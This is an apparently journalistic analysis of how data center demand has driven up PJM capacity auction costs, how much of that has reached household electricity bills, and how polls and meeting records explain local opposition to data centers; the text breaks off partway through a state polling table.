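Monitoring Analytics estimates the effect of data centers by rerunning each capacity auction without their load in the forecast. It counts the difference in charges as the cost of data centers. For the July 2026 auction, the difference was $6.3 billion, or 38% of all charges, according to the July *Market Monitor Report* (Monitoring Analytics, 2026). Over the last four auctions, it was $29.4 billion, or 46% of the $63.6 billion total reported in *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (Howland, 2026).

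The monitor's July report also gives the data center load in each forecast. The table takes the costs of the earlier auctions from RTO Insider and Utility Dive's reporting of the monitor's results. The 2026/27 figure is the four-auction total minus the figures for the other three auctions.

| Delivery year | Data center load in the forecast (MW) | Part of it above existing load (MW) | Charges attributed to data centers | Share of charges |
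|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025/26 | 7,927 | 4,654 | $9.3 billion | 63% |
| 2026/27 | 11,993 | 7,892 | $7.3 billion | 45% |
| 2027/28 | 17,071 | 13,018 | $6.5 billion | 40% |
| 2028/29 | 21,470 | 16,436 | $6.3 billion | 38% |

The cost attributed to data centers fell while their load nearly tripled, probably mainly because of the collar. Once the price reaches the maximum, more data centers add to the shortage but add little to the charges. The minimum price may matter too. At that minimum, $175 per megawatt-day, the capacity bought in July would have cost about $8.8 billion even without data centers. If the monitor kept the minimum in its calculation, removing data centers could have saved at most $7.6 billion.

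The effect of data centers is clearer in megawatts than in dollars. The July shortfall corresponds to about 7,300 MW of peak demand, and the forecast included 21,470 MW from data centers. PJM would have met its target with about a third less data center demand. This supports the monitor's June 2025 conclusion that capacity market conditions were "almost entirely the result of large load additions from data centers" (American Public Power Association).

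Other causes look larger in dollar terms. Without data centers, the 2025/26 auction would still have cost $5.4 billion, more than twice the previous auction's cost, and there was no collar that year to keep the price up. The percentages also need not add up to 100% across causes, because when supply is tight, removing any large block of demand or adding any large block of supply lowers the price steeply. The same method would therefore attribute a large part of the same bill to each of several causes.

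One such estimate, from 2024, concerned PJM's rule at the time of leaving out certain power plants that their owners wanted to close but had to keep running for reliability. The organization that represents PJM's state regulators calculated that leaving out two such plants, both owned by Talen Energy, would add about $14.5 billion to the cost of the next auction, according to Utility Dive. That is almost as much as the entire previous auction cost. The monitor itself supported the complaint about the rule. PJM now enters specific plants of this kind at a price of zero, but the auctions have kept reaching the cap, so the old rule can't have been the only problem.

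### Retirements, slow connections and the reliability model

PJM says data centers played a large part in the price increase but were not the only cause. According to Marshall, a May 2026 PJM white paper also cited closures of coal and gas plants, the rising cost of building new ones and an outdated process for connecting them to the grid. PJM has a huge backlog of projects waiting for a connection.

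Retirements help explain the first jump in price. Between the auctions for 2024/25 and 2025/26, PJM's total supply, measured by rated capacity, fell by about 6,500 MW, not much less than the 7,927 MW of data centers in the 2025/26 forecast. Retirements explain less of what followed. By the July 2026 auction, total supply had recovered to 202,288 MW, almost its 2024/25 level, but the reserve had fallen from 20.4% to 14.7%. Growing demand must account for most of the fall in the reserve.

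Rated capacity overstates the recovery because PJM gives some new resources little credit. PJM has 16.3 GW of solar farms, for instance, but their owners' offers in July counted for only 2.1 GW. Meanwhile, coal offers fell by 3,541 MW between the last two auctions, mainly because owners plan to shut down old plants.

Slow grid connections help explain why high prices have not yet ended the shortage, though they did not create the new demand. If a company can't connect a new plant in time, a higher price mostly gives more money to the owners of existing plants. This is consistent with the monitor's view, since demand from data centers can outgrow supply only if supply is slow to respond.

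Greene and Willey (2026) argue in *The capacity market crisis is a design problem* that prices spiked because PJM has come to depend too much on spot prices. Customers are less exposed if their suppliers own their plants or signed long-term contracts before the spike, and PJM notes that the $16.4 billion is not the actual cost to customers for that reason. But reliance on spot prices better explains which customers a shortage hurts than what caused the shortage.

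The research firm SemiAnalysis argues that PJM's reliability model is to blame for the price increase. The model determines both the reserve target and how much each plant's capacity is discounted, so making it stricter can move PJM from adequate capacity to a shortage even if no one builds a data center or closes a power plant.

PJM's auction results give this argument some support. The reserve target was 14.7% for 2021/22 and has since risen to 20%. PJM obtained a 14.7% reserve for 2028/29, which counts as a serious shortfall today but would have met the earlier target. The discounts also changed sharply. For 2024/25, customers offered 9,321 MW of demand response and PJM counted it as 10,146 MW. A year later, under a new method, PJM counted 8,010 MW as only 6,085 MW.

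Still, the model cannot explain the whole shortage. The 2028/29 reserve would be three percentage points, or about 5,000 MW, short of even the 2024/25 target of 17.7%. Harsher discounts reduce the requirement as well as the supply, so they contribute less to the shortage than they first appear to. PJM also had reason to be more cautious about winter, because many gas plants it had counted on under its previous method failed during Winter Storm Elliott in December 2022.

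The evidence rules out any single cause for the price increase, including data centers. Data centers raised demand, retirements had already reduced supply, new plants could not connect quickly, and a stricter model raised the amount of capacity PJM had to buy. The auction then turned a modest gap between supply and demand into a very large bill. If one cause has to be singled out for the last two auctions, data centers are the best candidate, because total supply had stopped falling by then while their part of the forecast kept growing.

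### Should PJM count data centers that don't exist yet?

PJM and its market monitor largely agree that data centers raised demand, but they disagree about whether the resulting prices are legitimate. PJM spokesperson Jeff Shields told Marshall that the higher prices accurately reflected tightening supply and demand, and that "the markets are functioning correctly". The monitor considers it misleading to attribute the results to just supply and demand. It found the energy market competitive in the first quarter, and again for the first nine months of 2026 in Monitoring Analytics' November release of the same name (2026). But in May it judged the results of the three capacity auctions for 2025/26 through 2027/28 not competitive, mainly because of forecast demand from data centers.

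The dispute dates back to at least October 2024, when PJM published a rebuttal of the monitor's analysis of the 2025/26 auction, according to the American Public Power Association. Utilities have placed the responsibility on others. Gil Quiniones, chief executive of Commonwealth Edison, said in May 2026 that power plant owners and grid operators "must step up to increase capacity", Energy Connects reported.

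Much of the disagreement concerns data centers that have not been built yet. The forecast for 2028/29 included 21,470 MW of data center load, of which 16,436 MW, or 77%, was above the load of existing data centers. In the December 2025 auction for 2027/28, the monitor attributed $6.5 billion to data centers, including $6.2 billion to ones not yet built. Utility Dive reported that costs from forecast data centers came to $21.3 billion over the first three of the four auctions. That is more than 90% of the costs the monitor attributed to all data centers in those auctions.

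PJM has a good reason to count data centers before they open. It buys capacity about two years early, and if it left out data centers that then opened, it would not have enough power for everyone. But if it counts projects that never open, customers pay for capacity they don't need. Marshall quotes the monitor describing the price impacts as "not reversible", which suggests customers won't get that money back. The monitor would prefer that data centers buy capacity in a separate auction.

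State officials have raised the same objection about the next auction, for 2029/30, which PJM plans to hold in December 2026. *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut from forecast* (Howland, 2026) reports that state ratepayer advocates and the monitor want PJM to postpone the auction because they say going ahead could cost customers billions of dollars unnecessarily. PJM is introducing a stricter review of the large loads that utilities report, but the review will apply to its 2027 forecast, which it would normally finish in February, after the auction.

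Local opposition has become part of this argument. The Maryland Office of People's Counsel, the state's consumer advocate, cited "the adverse and worsening climate for local approvals of data centers" as well as the new review in its August letter to PJM, *Base Residual Auction for 2029/2030* (2026). If enough counties turn projects down, PJM may have to lower its forecast, and the auction would buy less capacity. Customers might not notice at first, because the July price would have been about $230 above the cap without the collar. PJM would probably have to remove thousands of megawatts from the forecast before the price fell below the cap.

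## How much of the increase has reached household bills?

Household bills have risen far less than PJM's wholesale price, though electricity prices in several PJM states have risen much faster than the national average. New Jersey's regulator estimated that typical bills would rise by 17% to 20% in June 2025, when the first very high capacity price took effect. Bills hardly changed a year later. For a household responsible for 2 kilowatts of peak demand, capacity now costs about $18 a month more than in 2024/25, if its supplier passes on the full auction price. Based on the market monitor's estimates, data centers account for about $9 of that household's current monthly capacity charge.

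### Why bills did not rise by 76%

The $58.75 rise in the wholesale price between the first quarters of 2025 and 2026 equals 5.9 cents per kilowatt-hour. An average US household uses about 875 kilowatt-hours a month, so it would have paid about $51 more a month if its supplier had passed on the whole increase immediately. EIA's *Electricity Monthly Update* (2026) gives an average US residential price of 18.16 cents per kilowatt-hour for August, which puts that household's monthly bill at about $159. The extra $51 would have raised the bill by only about a third, because much of the bill pays for things that PJM's markets don't price, such as local wires.

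In New Jersey, costs other than buying electricity can make up more than half of a household's bill. In February 2026, the utility PSE&G bought electricity for its customers at 10.938 cents per kilowatt-hour. At that price, the 650 kilowatt-hours that the state considers typical monthly household use would cost $71, or 39% of the estimated $180 bill.

Most suppliers also don't pass on wholesale prices at once. Each February, New Jersey's utilities hold an auction for a third of the electricity that households and small businesses will need over the next three years. The rates that began in June 2026 therefore combine contracts from 2024, 2025 and 2026, according to the New Jersey Board of Public Utilities (2026). The utilities pass on the cost without a profit. When a winter storm raises the spot price in January, a household on one of these rates doesn't pay more per kilowatt-hour that month.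 But suppliers that lose money in a storm are likely to ask for more at the next auction, and customers keep paying for expensive contracts after wholesale prices fall, since those signed in February 2026, for example, run until May 2029.

Suppliers know the capacity price before it takes effect each June, so large changes in bills tend to arrive then. Before the first jump, capacity made up only 5.4% of the wholesale price in the first five months of 2025, according to Monitoring Analytics, so a ninefold increase in the auction price could not raise bills anywhere near ninefold.

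Wholesale costs also rose faster than retail prices over a full year. *Electricity costs in PJM climbed 56% in 2025* (Behr, 2026) reports that the total wholesale cost reached $80.5 billion that year. Washington, D.C., had the largest year-over-year rise in the average retail price in the United States in November 2025, at 25.9%, Utility Dive reported.

### What capacity costs one household

A household that uses 2 kW, or 0.002 MW, when demand on the grid is highest would pay about $1.74 a month at $28.92 per megawatt-day (0.002 × $28.92 × 30 days). At $329.17, it would pay $19.75.

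This example assumes that the supplier buys all its capacity at PJM's main auction price and passes on the cost immediately, with no markup or tax. It also assumes that each kilowatt of peak demand requires one kilowatt of capacity. The requirement for 2028/29 is about 6% lower, so the example slightly overstates the cost. Utilities usually base a customer's share on demand during a few of the busiest hours of the previous summer. The cost is proportional to that demand, so a house using 4 kW in those hours, including air conditioning, would pay twice as much, and an apartment using 1 kW would pay half.

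The last column applies the market monitor's estimate of the data center share of capacity charges in each auction.

| Delivery year | Price per MW-day | Monthly capacity cost for 2 kW | Part attributed to data centers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | $1.74 | No estimate |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $16.20 | $10.20 |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $19.75 | $8.90 |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $20.01 | $8.00 |
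| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $19.50 | $7.40 |

The amounts attributed to data centers cover only capacity, and they fall mainly because of the price collar.

In June 2025, the cost in the example rose by $14.46 a month. Consumers for a Better Grid, a coalition that campaigns for lower bills, puts the increase at $16 to $20, which would fit a household with a peak demand of 2.2 to 2.8 kW.

Around Baltimore and in Dominion's territory, by contrast, the capacity price fell in the second year. Limited transmission had pushed the 2025/26 price to $466.35 for BGE, Baltimore's utility, and $444.26 for Dominion. Both moved to the common price of $329.17 a year later. The 2 kW household would have paid about $28 a month in Baltimore in the first year and about $20 in the second. When PJM (2025) announced the second price, it expected wholesale costs to rise modestly in most areas and fall in some.

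### How much bills have actually changed

New Jersey's estimates are especially useful because they cover each utility separately and hold monthly use at about 650 kilowatt-hours, so unusual weather doesn't distort the comparison. The table combines the June 2025 increases that CBS News reported with the board's figures for June 2026.

| Utility | Change in monthly bill, June 2025 | Change in monthly bill, June 2026 | Bill after the 2026 change |
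|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic City Electric | +$28 (17%) | +$0.22 (0.1%) | $201.76 |
| JCP&L | More than +$22 (20%) | +$2.23 (1.6%) | $137.47 |
| PSE&G | More than +$26 (17%) | −$3.23 (−1.8%) | $180.23 |
| Rockland Electric | More than +$25 (18%) | −$1.17 (−0.7%) | $168.93 |

The 2025 increases were larger than the capacity example alone would produce, and surprisingly large for a state that renews only a third of its supply each year. PJM's delays may be part of the reason, since suppliers signed some of the older contracts before anyone knew the capacity price for 2025/26.

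The 2026 figures don't include bill credits that Governor Mikie Sherrill ordered, which reduce what households pay but not what the power costs. In WHYY's *New Jersey ratepayers will catch a break on electricity prices*, Brian Lipman, New Jersey's ratepayer advocate, said of the second year, "The pain is still there, but at least we're not increasing it." In late 2026, it can be true that bills have stopped rising and are still far higher than two years ago.

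Illinois customers of Commonwealth Edison and Ameren pay supply prices in 2026 that are about 29% to 50% higher than two years earlier, according to Sherman. He attributes both increases largely to capacity auctions and says capacity makes up about 20% of the supply part of the bill. The increases exclude delivery charges, so total bills rose by a smaller percentage. Ameren's grid is outside PJM, and its capacity price rose about 14-fold over the same two years, so PJM's market design can't be the only reason for the state's higher prices.

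Pennsylvania publishes a "price to compare", the supply rate for customers who stay with their utility instead of choosing another supplier. The residential average for 2026 is 15% higher than in 2025, according to the Pennsylvania Independent Fiscal Office's *Pennsylvania Electricity Update* (2026), which attributes recent increases largely to wholesale energy costs. Rate increases to fund local network improvements have also raised bills.

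State averages give a rougher idea of how prices have changed for customers of PECO in the Philadelphia area, BGE, AEP Ohio and Dominion. In November 2025, the average price for all customers, including businesses, was 20.3% higher than a year earlier in Pennsylvania and 18.6% higher in Ohio, compared with 6.8% nationally. In February 2026, the increases were 26.3% in Virginia, 21.9% in Ohio and 19.5% in Pennsylvania, compared with 9.0% nationally, according to EIA data in Facilities Dive (2026). US residential prices rose less, by 7.4%, so these state figures may overstate the increase for households.

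Maryland's residential electricity price in March 2026 was 22.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, up 17% in a year. EIA first published a price of 35 cents, an 89% increase that would have made Maryland the second most expensive state for electricity. It corrected the figure after Maryland Public Service Commission staff noticed that it didn't match the rates utilities were charging, according to the commission's *U.S. EIA Corrects Maryland Electricity Price Data*.

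By August 2026, both summers in the year-over-year comparison had high capacity prices, and increases had slowed. Washington, D.C., was still up 14.0%, the largest increase in PJM and the third-largest in the country. The US residential price was up 3.4%.

EIA calculates these prices by dividing utilities' revenue by the electricity they sell, so comparisons between seasons are unreliable. Illinois's residential price rose from 16.36 cents per kilowatt-hour in January 2026 to 23.85 cents in May, according to the Maryland Public Service Commission's *Residential Retail Electricity Prices* (2026). Much of that 46% increase may reflect lower use in spring, when households pay the same fixed monthly charges for fewer kilowatt-hours.

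### Why some states are more exposed

In New Jersey, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Delaware, Ohio, Illinois and Washington, D.C., most households get their power from suppliers that buy it in the market. In most other parts of PJM, utilities still own many of the plants that serve their customers, and state regulators set rates that cover the cost of running those plants plus a permitted profit.

A utility's ownership of power plants protects its customers because a higher capacity price doesn't make an old plant more expensive to run. If a utility owns enough capacity to meet 90% of its needs, it pays the market price only on the remaining 10%. Some utilities supply their own capacity outside the auction. Others sell their plants' capacity in the auction and buy what their customers need, and the revenue can offset most of the cost.

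In the market-based states and D.C., residential prices ranged from 19.4 to 25.4 cents per kilowatt-hour in May 2026. In the others they ranged from 14.5 to 18.2 cents, except in Michigan, where the price was 22.0 cents. Prices differed before the capacity spike too, so these figures don't show how much ownership saved customers. Some of the states are also only partly in PJM.

Retail prices can rise sharply even in a state where utilities own power plants, as Virginia's 26.3% increase shows. Dominion owns plants, but it still has to buy fuel, and regulators can let it raise rates to pay for new plants and lines. The 26.3% figure covers all customers in a month that followed a severe storm, so it shouldn't be read as the increase in a typical Dominion household's bill.

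How quickly price changes reach bills in a market-based state also depends on how the state buys power. PJM's *States Can Promote Affordability and Reliability* (2026) recommends that states check whether utilities' purchases for customers who haven't chosen a supplier protect those customers enough when prices are high. New Jersey's three-year contracts spread out an increase, while buying for shorter periods passes on both increases and reductions faster, but neither method makes power cheaper on average.

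Data centers can also add to delivery charges. In *Talk on Data Center Reform is Cheap. Our Electricity Bills Are Not*, Jacobs (2026) of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, argues that Commonwealth Edison's customers share the cost of transmission built for new data centers. Jacobs also argues that the security deposits the utility proposed would protect it if a data center customer failed, but wouldn't change who pays for the lines. Jacobs doesn't estimate the cost per household.

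### Will data centers add $70 a month by 2028?

The best-known projection, by the environmental group NRDC, is that an average family in PJM would pay about $70 more a month by 2028 because of forecast data center growth. According to NRDC's *Building Data Centers Without Breaking PJM*, this estimate depends on PJM adding 5 to 7 GW of data centers a year but only 2 to 3 GW of new supply. It also depends on the price cap rising by about 85% after 2027/28, and on customers paying $27 billion to $30 billion a year for capacity, or $163 billion in total through 2033.

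NRDC's forecast assumed that the cap would expire, but in April 2026 FERC extended it, at about $325 per megawatt-day, for two more auctions. The first of these cost $16.4 billion, as NRDC noted in *Continued High PJM Prices Show Need to Better Manage Data Center Load*. NRDC's estimate of the cost without a cap was still close to the result of PJM's simulation, $29.7 billion.

Even with the higher cap, $70 a month looks too high for a typical household. At 85% above the 2027/28 price, a household with a peak demand of 2 kW would pay about $37 a month for all its capacity, including the part unrelated to data centers. The charge would reach $70 only if the household's peak demand were almost 4 kW.

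Pennsylvania's estimate of the cap's savings implies a household with lower peak demand. The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Governor Shapiro's Legal Action Again Prevents Price Hike* (2026) puts the saving at about $207 per household in 2028/29, or 9% of the average bill. Dividing that by the difference between the capped price and PJM's simulated price gives a peak demand of about 2.5 kW. Without the cap, that household would have paid about $42 a month for capacity. The governor's office has a reason to emphasize the saving, but its figure fits PJM's prices better than NRDC's does.

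The cap's extension covers the auctions for 2028/29 and 2029/30. If the cap then ends while supply is still short, households could still face a much higher charge, with the increase NRDC expected arriving about two years late.

### The case that data centers lower bills

*Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026) estimates that data centers reduced average US retail electricity rates between 2015 and 2024. Electricity rates have to cover the large fixed costs of plants and wires, and a utility that sells more power can spread those costs over more kilowatt-hours. This can lower rates even though higher demand usually raises prices.

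Suppose the average rate is 12 cents per kilowatt-hour, but supplying one more kilowatt-hour costs only 6 cents because the plants and wires already exist. If sales rise by 10%, total costs rise by 5%, and the average cost falls by almost 5%. This holds while the grid has spare capacity. After that, supplying more power requires new plants and lines, and average rates fall only if the cost of each additional kilowatt-hour, including that construction, is still below the old average.

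Watten and his co-authors argue that this was true almost everywhere in the years they studied. When companies expect demand to last, they build new plants, which tend to be cheaper than the existing mix, and larger networks cost less per unit delivered. Studies of hot days and other brief increases in demand don't capture this, because such increases don't lead companies to build plants.

Past prices give the argument some support. US electricity demand rose in the second half of the 20th century while inflation-adjusted prices fell. Virginia added more data centers than any other state between 2015 and 2024, but its residential prices rose by about the national average. Residential prices rose most in California, which added few data centers relative to its electricity demand.

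Such comparisons can't establish cause, because developers may choose states where they expect power to stay cheap. The economists therefore looked for an instrument, a variable that drew data centers to some states for reasons unrelated to electricity prices. They used the length of the interstate highways planned for each state in 1947. Data centers need fiber-optic cables, which often follow interstates, and a planner in 1947 could not have been responding to electricity prices 70 years later.

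One study of the 48 contiguous states estimates that 10% more data center capacity lowers the average residential electricity price by about 0.4%, with a 95% confidence interval for the reduction of about 0.1% to 1.2%. It also found that residential customers tended to pay less where sales to businesses had grown. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that households generally subsidize large customers, though it is only a correlation.

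The highway plan is a fairly weak instrument in the main estimate. Its first-stage F statistic, a common measure of how well an instrument predicts the variable it stands in for, is 7.9, below the usual threshold of 10. Weak instruments can produce estimates that are misleading and look too precise. The economists therefore used a test designed for weak instruments, which still rejected a price increase. For 2019 to 2024, the instrument is much stronger, with an F statistic of 21.6, but the estimated reduction is only half as large.

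That matters for their claim that data centers cut the average residential customer's rates by 6% between 2019 and 2024. They get 6% by applying the larger estimate to those years, but the estimate for 2019 to 2024 alone would give about 3%. They found no effect on year-to-year changes, which they take as a sign that the reduction needs time to appear.

A test for weak instruments can't show whether the highway plan affects electricity prices other than through data centers. The study accounts for each state's population and economic output, but states with long planned networks may also be physically larger, with different power plants and land costs. Because the plan never changes, the economists can't use it to follow one state over time and have to compare different states within a region. An ordinary regression that follows states over time gives a rate reduction of only 0.03% for 10%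 more capacity. The study is good evidence that data centers did not cause a large rate increase through 2024 in the states that hosted them, but it is weaker evidence of how much they reduced rates.

Watten and Blanford work for EPRI, a research institute funded largely by electric utilities, which can profit from new demand. Bistline works for Watershed, a climate software company. The objections above would apply regardless of who did the work.

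Wiser, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (LBNL), a federal laboratory in California, reached a similar result using a different method. Their paper, *Factors influencing recent trends in retail electricity prices in the United States*, examined customer demand alongside natural gas prices, storms, wildfires, solar and wind power, and state requirements to buy renewable energy. States where demand grew tended to have below-average price increases, and the largest increases were in the Northeast and on the West Coast. Wildfire costs explain much of California's nearly 40% increase between 2021 and 2024. But Watten and his colleagues point out that this work doesn't show that growing demand caused the smaller increases, since industry may have moved to states with cheap power.

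### Why both findings can be right

The Watten study covers the period through 2024, before the first very high capacity price took effect in June 2025. The study warns that limits on supply could reverse its result, and lists a backlog of gas turbine orders, scarce transformers, solar tariffs and stalled federal approvals for wind and solar projects. It also warns that if utilities build for data centers that never open, the remaining customers will have to cover the fixed costs.

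Market rules matter as much as the dates, because the fixed-cost argument works best for a utility that owns its plants and charges customers what those plants cost. PJM's auction pays every seller the same price, so a new data center can make everyone else's power more expensive even if it pays more than the cost of serving it. Watten and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that a large increase in demand can raise payments to existing plants in market-based states unless long-term contracts fix the price.

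Comparing states can also hide an effect they share. A data center in Virginia can raise the capacity price in New Jersey, so a regional increase may not appear as a difference between states with many data centers and states with few. The economists tested for effects on neighboring states and found a small price increase that was not statistically significant. But the F statistic for that test was only 0.7, so the test can't rule out a large effect.

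The auction results are better evidence for PJM since June 2025 than a national average that ends in 2024. They show that data center demand has raised household bills through capacity charges, though by far less than 76%. Lower fixed costs per kilowatt-hour may have offset some of that increase, especially where utilities own their plants. LBNL's *Retail Electricity Price Trends and Drivers* (2026) includes data for 2025, but the higher capacity price applied for only seven months of that year. Measuring the net effect will also require data from 2026 and a comparison of PJM with other grids, rather than among states that share PJM's capacity price.

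## Why do residents object, and how much do power bills matter?

When opponents of local data centers give reasons in their own words, they mention water, energy use and the environment more often than their electricity bills, though bills tend to come first when pollsters offer a list of concerns. Rising bills have probably added to the opposition, but the evidence suggests that most Americans would oppose a data center in their area even if they weren't worried about energy costs. Blocking a local data center would also do little to lower residents' bills, because customers across PJM share the cost of capacity.

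### The reasons people give

In April 2026 Gallup followed up its March poll with a web survey that asked people to explain their position in their own words. The survey had 2,054 respondents, according to AI Directory. Jones reports that half of the opponents mentioned data centers' use of resources, including 18% who named water and 18% who named energy. Gallup also counted worries about farmland and deforestation as resource concerns, according to the Washington Examiner's *Majority of Americans oppose AI data centers being built in their areas*. Another 16% mentioned pollution, including noise. About a fifth mentioned quality-of-life problems such as traffic, and a similar share mentioned economic costs. Most of the rest objected to AI itself.

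Only 15% of opponents named higher utility bills as a reason, according to Pluribus News' *Data centers plunge in popularity as energy costs rise*. Some who said "energy" may also have been thinking of their bills. But even if all of them were, and nobody gave both answers, only a third of opponents would have given a reason related to bills.

Supporters agreed with each other more. Two-thirds gave economic reasons, with 55% naming jobs and 13% tax revenue.

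The University of Virginia also asked an open-ended question in its June survey and got similar answers. Opponents most often used the words "water", "resources" and "environment", while supporters used "jobs", "community" and "future". "Water" and "power" were the most common words among opponents in both parties, though Democrats mentioned the environment much more often than Republicans did.

Concerns rank differently when pollsters give people a list of answers to choose from. *What do people know about data centers?* (Plautz and Marshall, 2026) reports that the 2,093 adults in Politico's January 2026 poll ranked higher electricity prices and the risk of blackouts as the main drawbacks, above noise and environmental damage. In May, Verasight asked what people would think about if a company proposed a data center in their community, and 58.8% chose higher energy or water prices, while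 50.4% chose environmental effects. *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, and Pollution*, from the climate advocacy group Climate Power, describes a poll that showed voters two concerns at a time and asked which was worse. Voters picked utility costs in 64% of the pairings that included them.

An open-ended survey question shows which objections come to mind first, while a list of possible objections reminds people of drawbacks they care about but hadn't thought of. Neither format shows what would change their minds, since someone who ticks "higher prices" may have already opposed the project because of the noise.

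### What people argue about in meetings and online

In *Local community opposition to data centers is clear and growing*, Rauh, Reece and Simko (2026) studied what people say in front of the officials who decide, using nearly 150,000 transcripts of local government meetings held in 48 states from 2007 to 2026. They found 1,707 meetings where people discussed data centers. The share of such meetings rose from less than 1% in early 2023 to nearly 10% since March 2026.

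Land use came up most often. Like electricity, water and other utilities, it appeared in roughly 25% to 40% of the discussions, while noise and traffic appeared in 10% to 15%. Speakers were most positive about economic development and most negative about air quality. Positive remarks outnumbered negative ones by nearly 25 percentage points when only officials discussed data centers, but negative remarks led by about 60 points when members of the public did most of the talking.

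The people who go to meetings usually care most, so these figures can't stand in for a poll. *Data center developers face mounting resistance in the U.S.* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that 90% of public comments at hundreds of local meetings were negative, and that figure has the same limitation. Rauh and his co-authors also relied on an AI model to sort about 10,000 short passages. The model agreed with them on tone for 76% of the 128 passages they had sorted by hand as a check. Most errors involved neutral passages, and the model mistook only three of 50 negative passages for positive ones.

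The study's categories are a bigger problem for anyone interested in bills, because they group complaints about electricity prices with complaints about strain on the grid and the amount of power a data center would use. The study therefore can't show how often residents talked about what they pay.

Koyama, Chen and Saxena (2026), in *The Infrastructure Divide*, analyzed 798 posts on the discussion site Reddit and the 102,328 comments under them. An AI model classified 246 posts as against data centers, 96 as in favor and 456 as neither. The posts against data centers fell into four groups:

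- 43% were about the use of scarce resources such as water and power.
- 34% were about secrecy and disputed approvals.
- 13% were about political opposition, such as Senator Bernie Sanders's call for a national pause.
- 8% were about who profits and who pays.

Reddit users aren't representative of people who live near data centers, and some of the posts concern a project in Canada. The researchers also told the model to count any post expressing concern about water, electricity, costs or health as opposition, even if the writer didn't want to stop a project. This helped resources rank first among the objections.

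The second group is more informative, because poll questions about costs and benefits tend to miss it. *A Question of Fit* (Kassir, 2026), a California Institute of Technology report, explains how secrecy can create opponents. Developers use nondisclosure agreements and hidden ownership to keep their plans predictable, and many residents conclude that the company has something to hide. In Montour County, Pennsylvania, residents began asking whether the land was for Amazon when the power company Talen Energy asked to rezone hundreds of acres of farmland for industry. "There's an automatic lack of trust there," an organizer with the campaign group Food and Water Watch told Heatmap, adding that it extends to people's own government.

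Some residents object simply because a data center would be close to their homes. According to Fortune (2026), one was planned for Larry Shank's backyard in East Vincent Township, Pennsylvania, and he asked the township supervisors, "Would you want this built in your backyard?"

### How much of the objection is to AI?

Researchers disagree about why residents object to data centers. The *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026), from the University of Virginia's National Security Institute, describes an experiment that compared data centers with landfills, warehouses and nuclear plants. The institute concluded that people weigh the pros and cons of the other three but judge a data center by their opinion of the whole AI industry. TechSpot's *Data center backlash isn't about AI, it's about who pays the bills* (2026) reports that Andy Masley, a researcher who reviewed the polling, found that bills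 and noise drive the protests much more than distrust of AI does.

Some results support the institute. In the September survey by Public First and the think tank ITIF, respondents favored a local warehouse by a net 21 points but opposed a local data center by a net 20. Warehouses also take up land and bring traffic, so something else must explain the difference. It could be AI, but it could equally be data centers' use of power and water. The AI Policy Institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* reports that opposition fell from 57% to 38% when the question added AI safety rules. The group campaigns for such rules, and almost any reassurance might have lowered opposition somewhat.

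The Annenberg and Change Research results fit Masley's view better. Heavy AI users opposed local data centers about as often as other people, and mentioning AI in the question made no real difference to opposition. Dislike of AI is probably a secondary reason for objecting.

### Do higher bills explain the opposition?

The timing gives some support to the idea that rising power bills increased opposition. In March 2025, Change Research found twice as much support as opposition for local data centers. PJM's first very high capacity price reached bills in June, and by December a majority of voters opposed local data centers. But Change Research points out that large projects by Meta, Google, Microsoft and Amazon became visible across the country in the same months, and that public hearings put them in the news. The timing alone therefore can't show how much of the change came from bills and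 how much from publicity.

Rising bills explain the opposition less well in 2026. The annual increase in the average US residential electricity price slowed from 7.4% in February to 3.4% in August, and New Jersey's bills barely changed in June. But opposition kept rising, by 12 points between Annenberg's spring and summer surveys. People could still have been reacting to bills that stayed high, or they could have only then begun to blame data centers for them.

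In a May 2026 survey by the polling firm Embold Research, nearly three-quarters of voters expected a nearby data center to raise local power prices, and 59% expected a marked increase, according to Techstrong IT. Embold's chief executive, Mike Greenfield, told Pluribus News that the growing opposition is "mostly about energy costs".

Jamil Davis, who organizes for Black Voters Matter in northern Florida, said utility bills and data centers came up "almost every time" he knocked on doors (Mahoney, *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, 2026). In Oneonta, New York, where more than 700 residents signed a petition for a ban, Mark Pauquette said his bills had been $50 to $100 for a decade but had not dropped below $200 in the last two summers (NationofChange, *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home*, 2026). Both places are outside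 PJM, so PJM's capacity price can't have caused the anger there.

People who expect higher prices don't necessarily oppose data centers, though. In the November 2025 survey that Stephen Ansolabehere designed, 66% of respondents expected a data center to raise electricity prices, but only 32% opposed one in their area and about 40% supported one, according to Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows* (2026).

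The best evidence that bills matter comes from Politico's January poll, in which a $10 increase in monthly energy bills cut support for a local data center in half. At $25, 48% of the people who had been open to one were against it, and at $50 almost 60% were. In the earlier example of a household with 2 kW of peak demand, data centers account for about $9 of the monthly capacity charge, so the real cost in PJM is close to the $10 that halved support. But the poll made the increase depend on the local project, while people in PJM pay the $9 whether or not their own town has a data center.

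Gallup's March poll suggests that worry about energy explains little of the opposition to local data centers. Among people who worried about the availability and affordability of energy, 73% opposed a local data center, compared with 65% of those who didn't worry. The gap was much wider for worry about the environment, with 78% opposed among those who worried and 52% among the rest. Even if energy worries caused the whole 8-point gap, removing them would leave about two-thirds of Americans opposed. However, the question was about energy in general, and someone who isn't worried about the nation's energy could still expect a data center to raise the local electric bill.

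Ansolabehere found that people who thought a data center would lower electricity prices were 36 points more likely to support one than people who thought it would raise them. When he accounted for their expectations about pollution, jobs, growth and quality of life, the link between price expectations and support weakened by about half. The Salata Institute reports that expected quality of life was nearly three times as important as any other factor.

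This probably understates the role of bills. People may expect a worse quality of life partly because they expect to pay more, and the calculation would then count some of the effect of bills as an effect of quality of life. Saying that a project would make the community a worse place to live is also close to saying that one opposes it. The 36-point figure is weak too, because only 8% of the 1,000 respondents, or about 80 people, expected prices to fall.

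State polls don't show clearly stronger opposition to data centers inside PJM than elsewhere. There should be a clear difference if PJM's electricity prices were the main cause. The table uses figures that Pluribus News collected in the first half of 2026.

| State | In PJM? | Oppose | Support | Opponents among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
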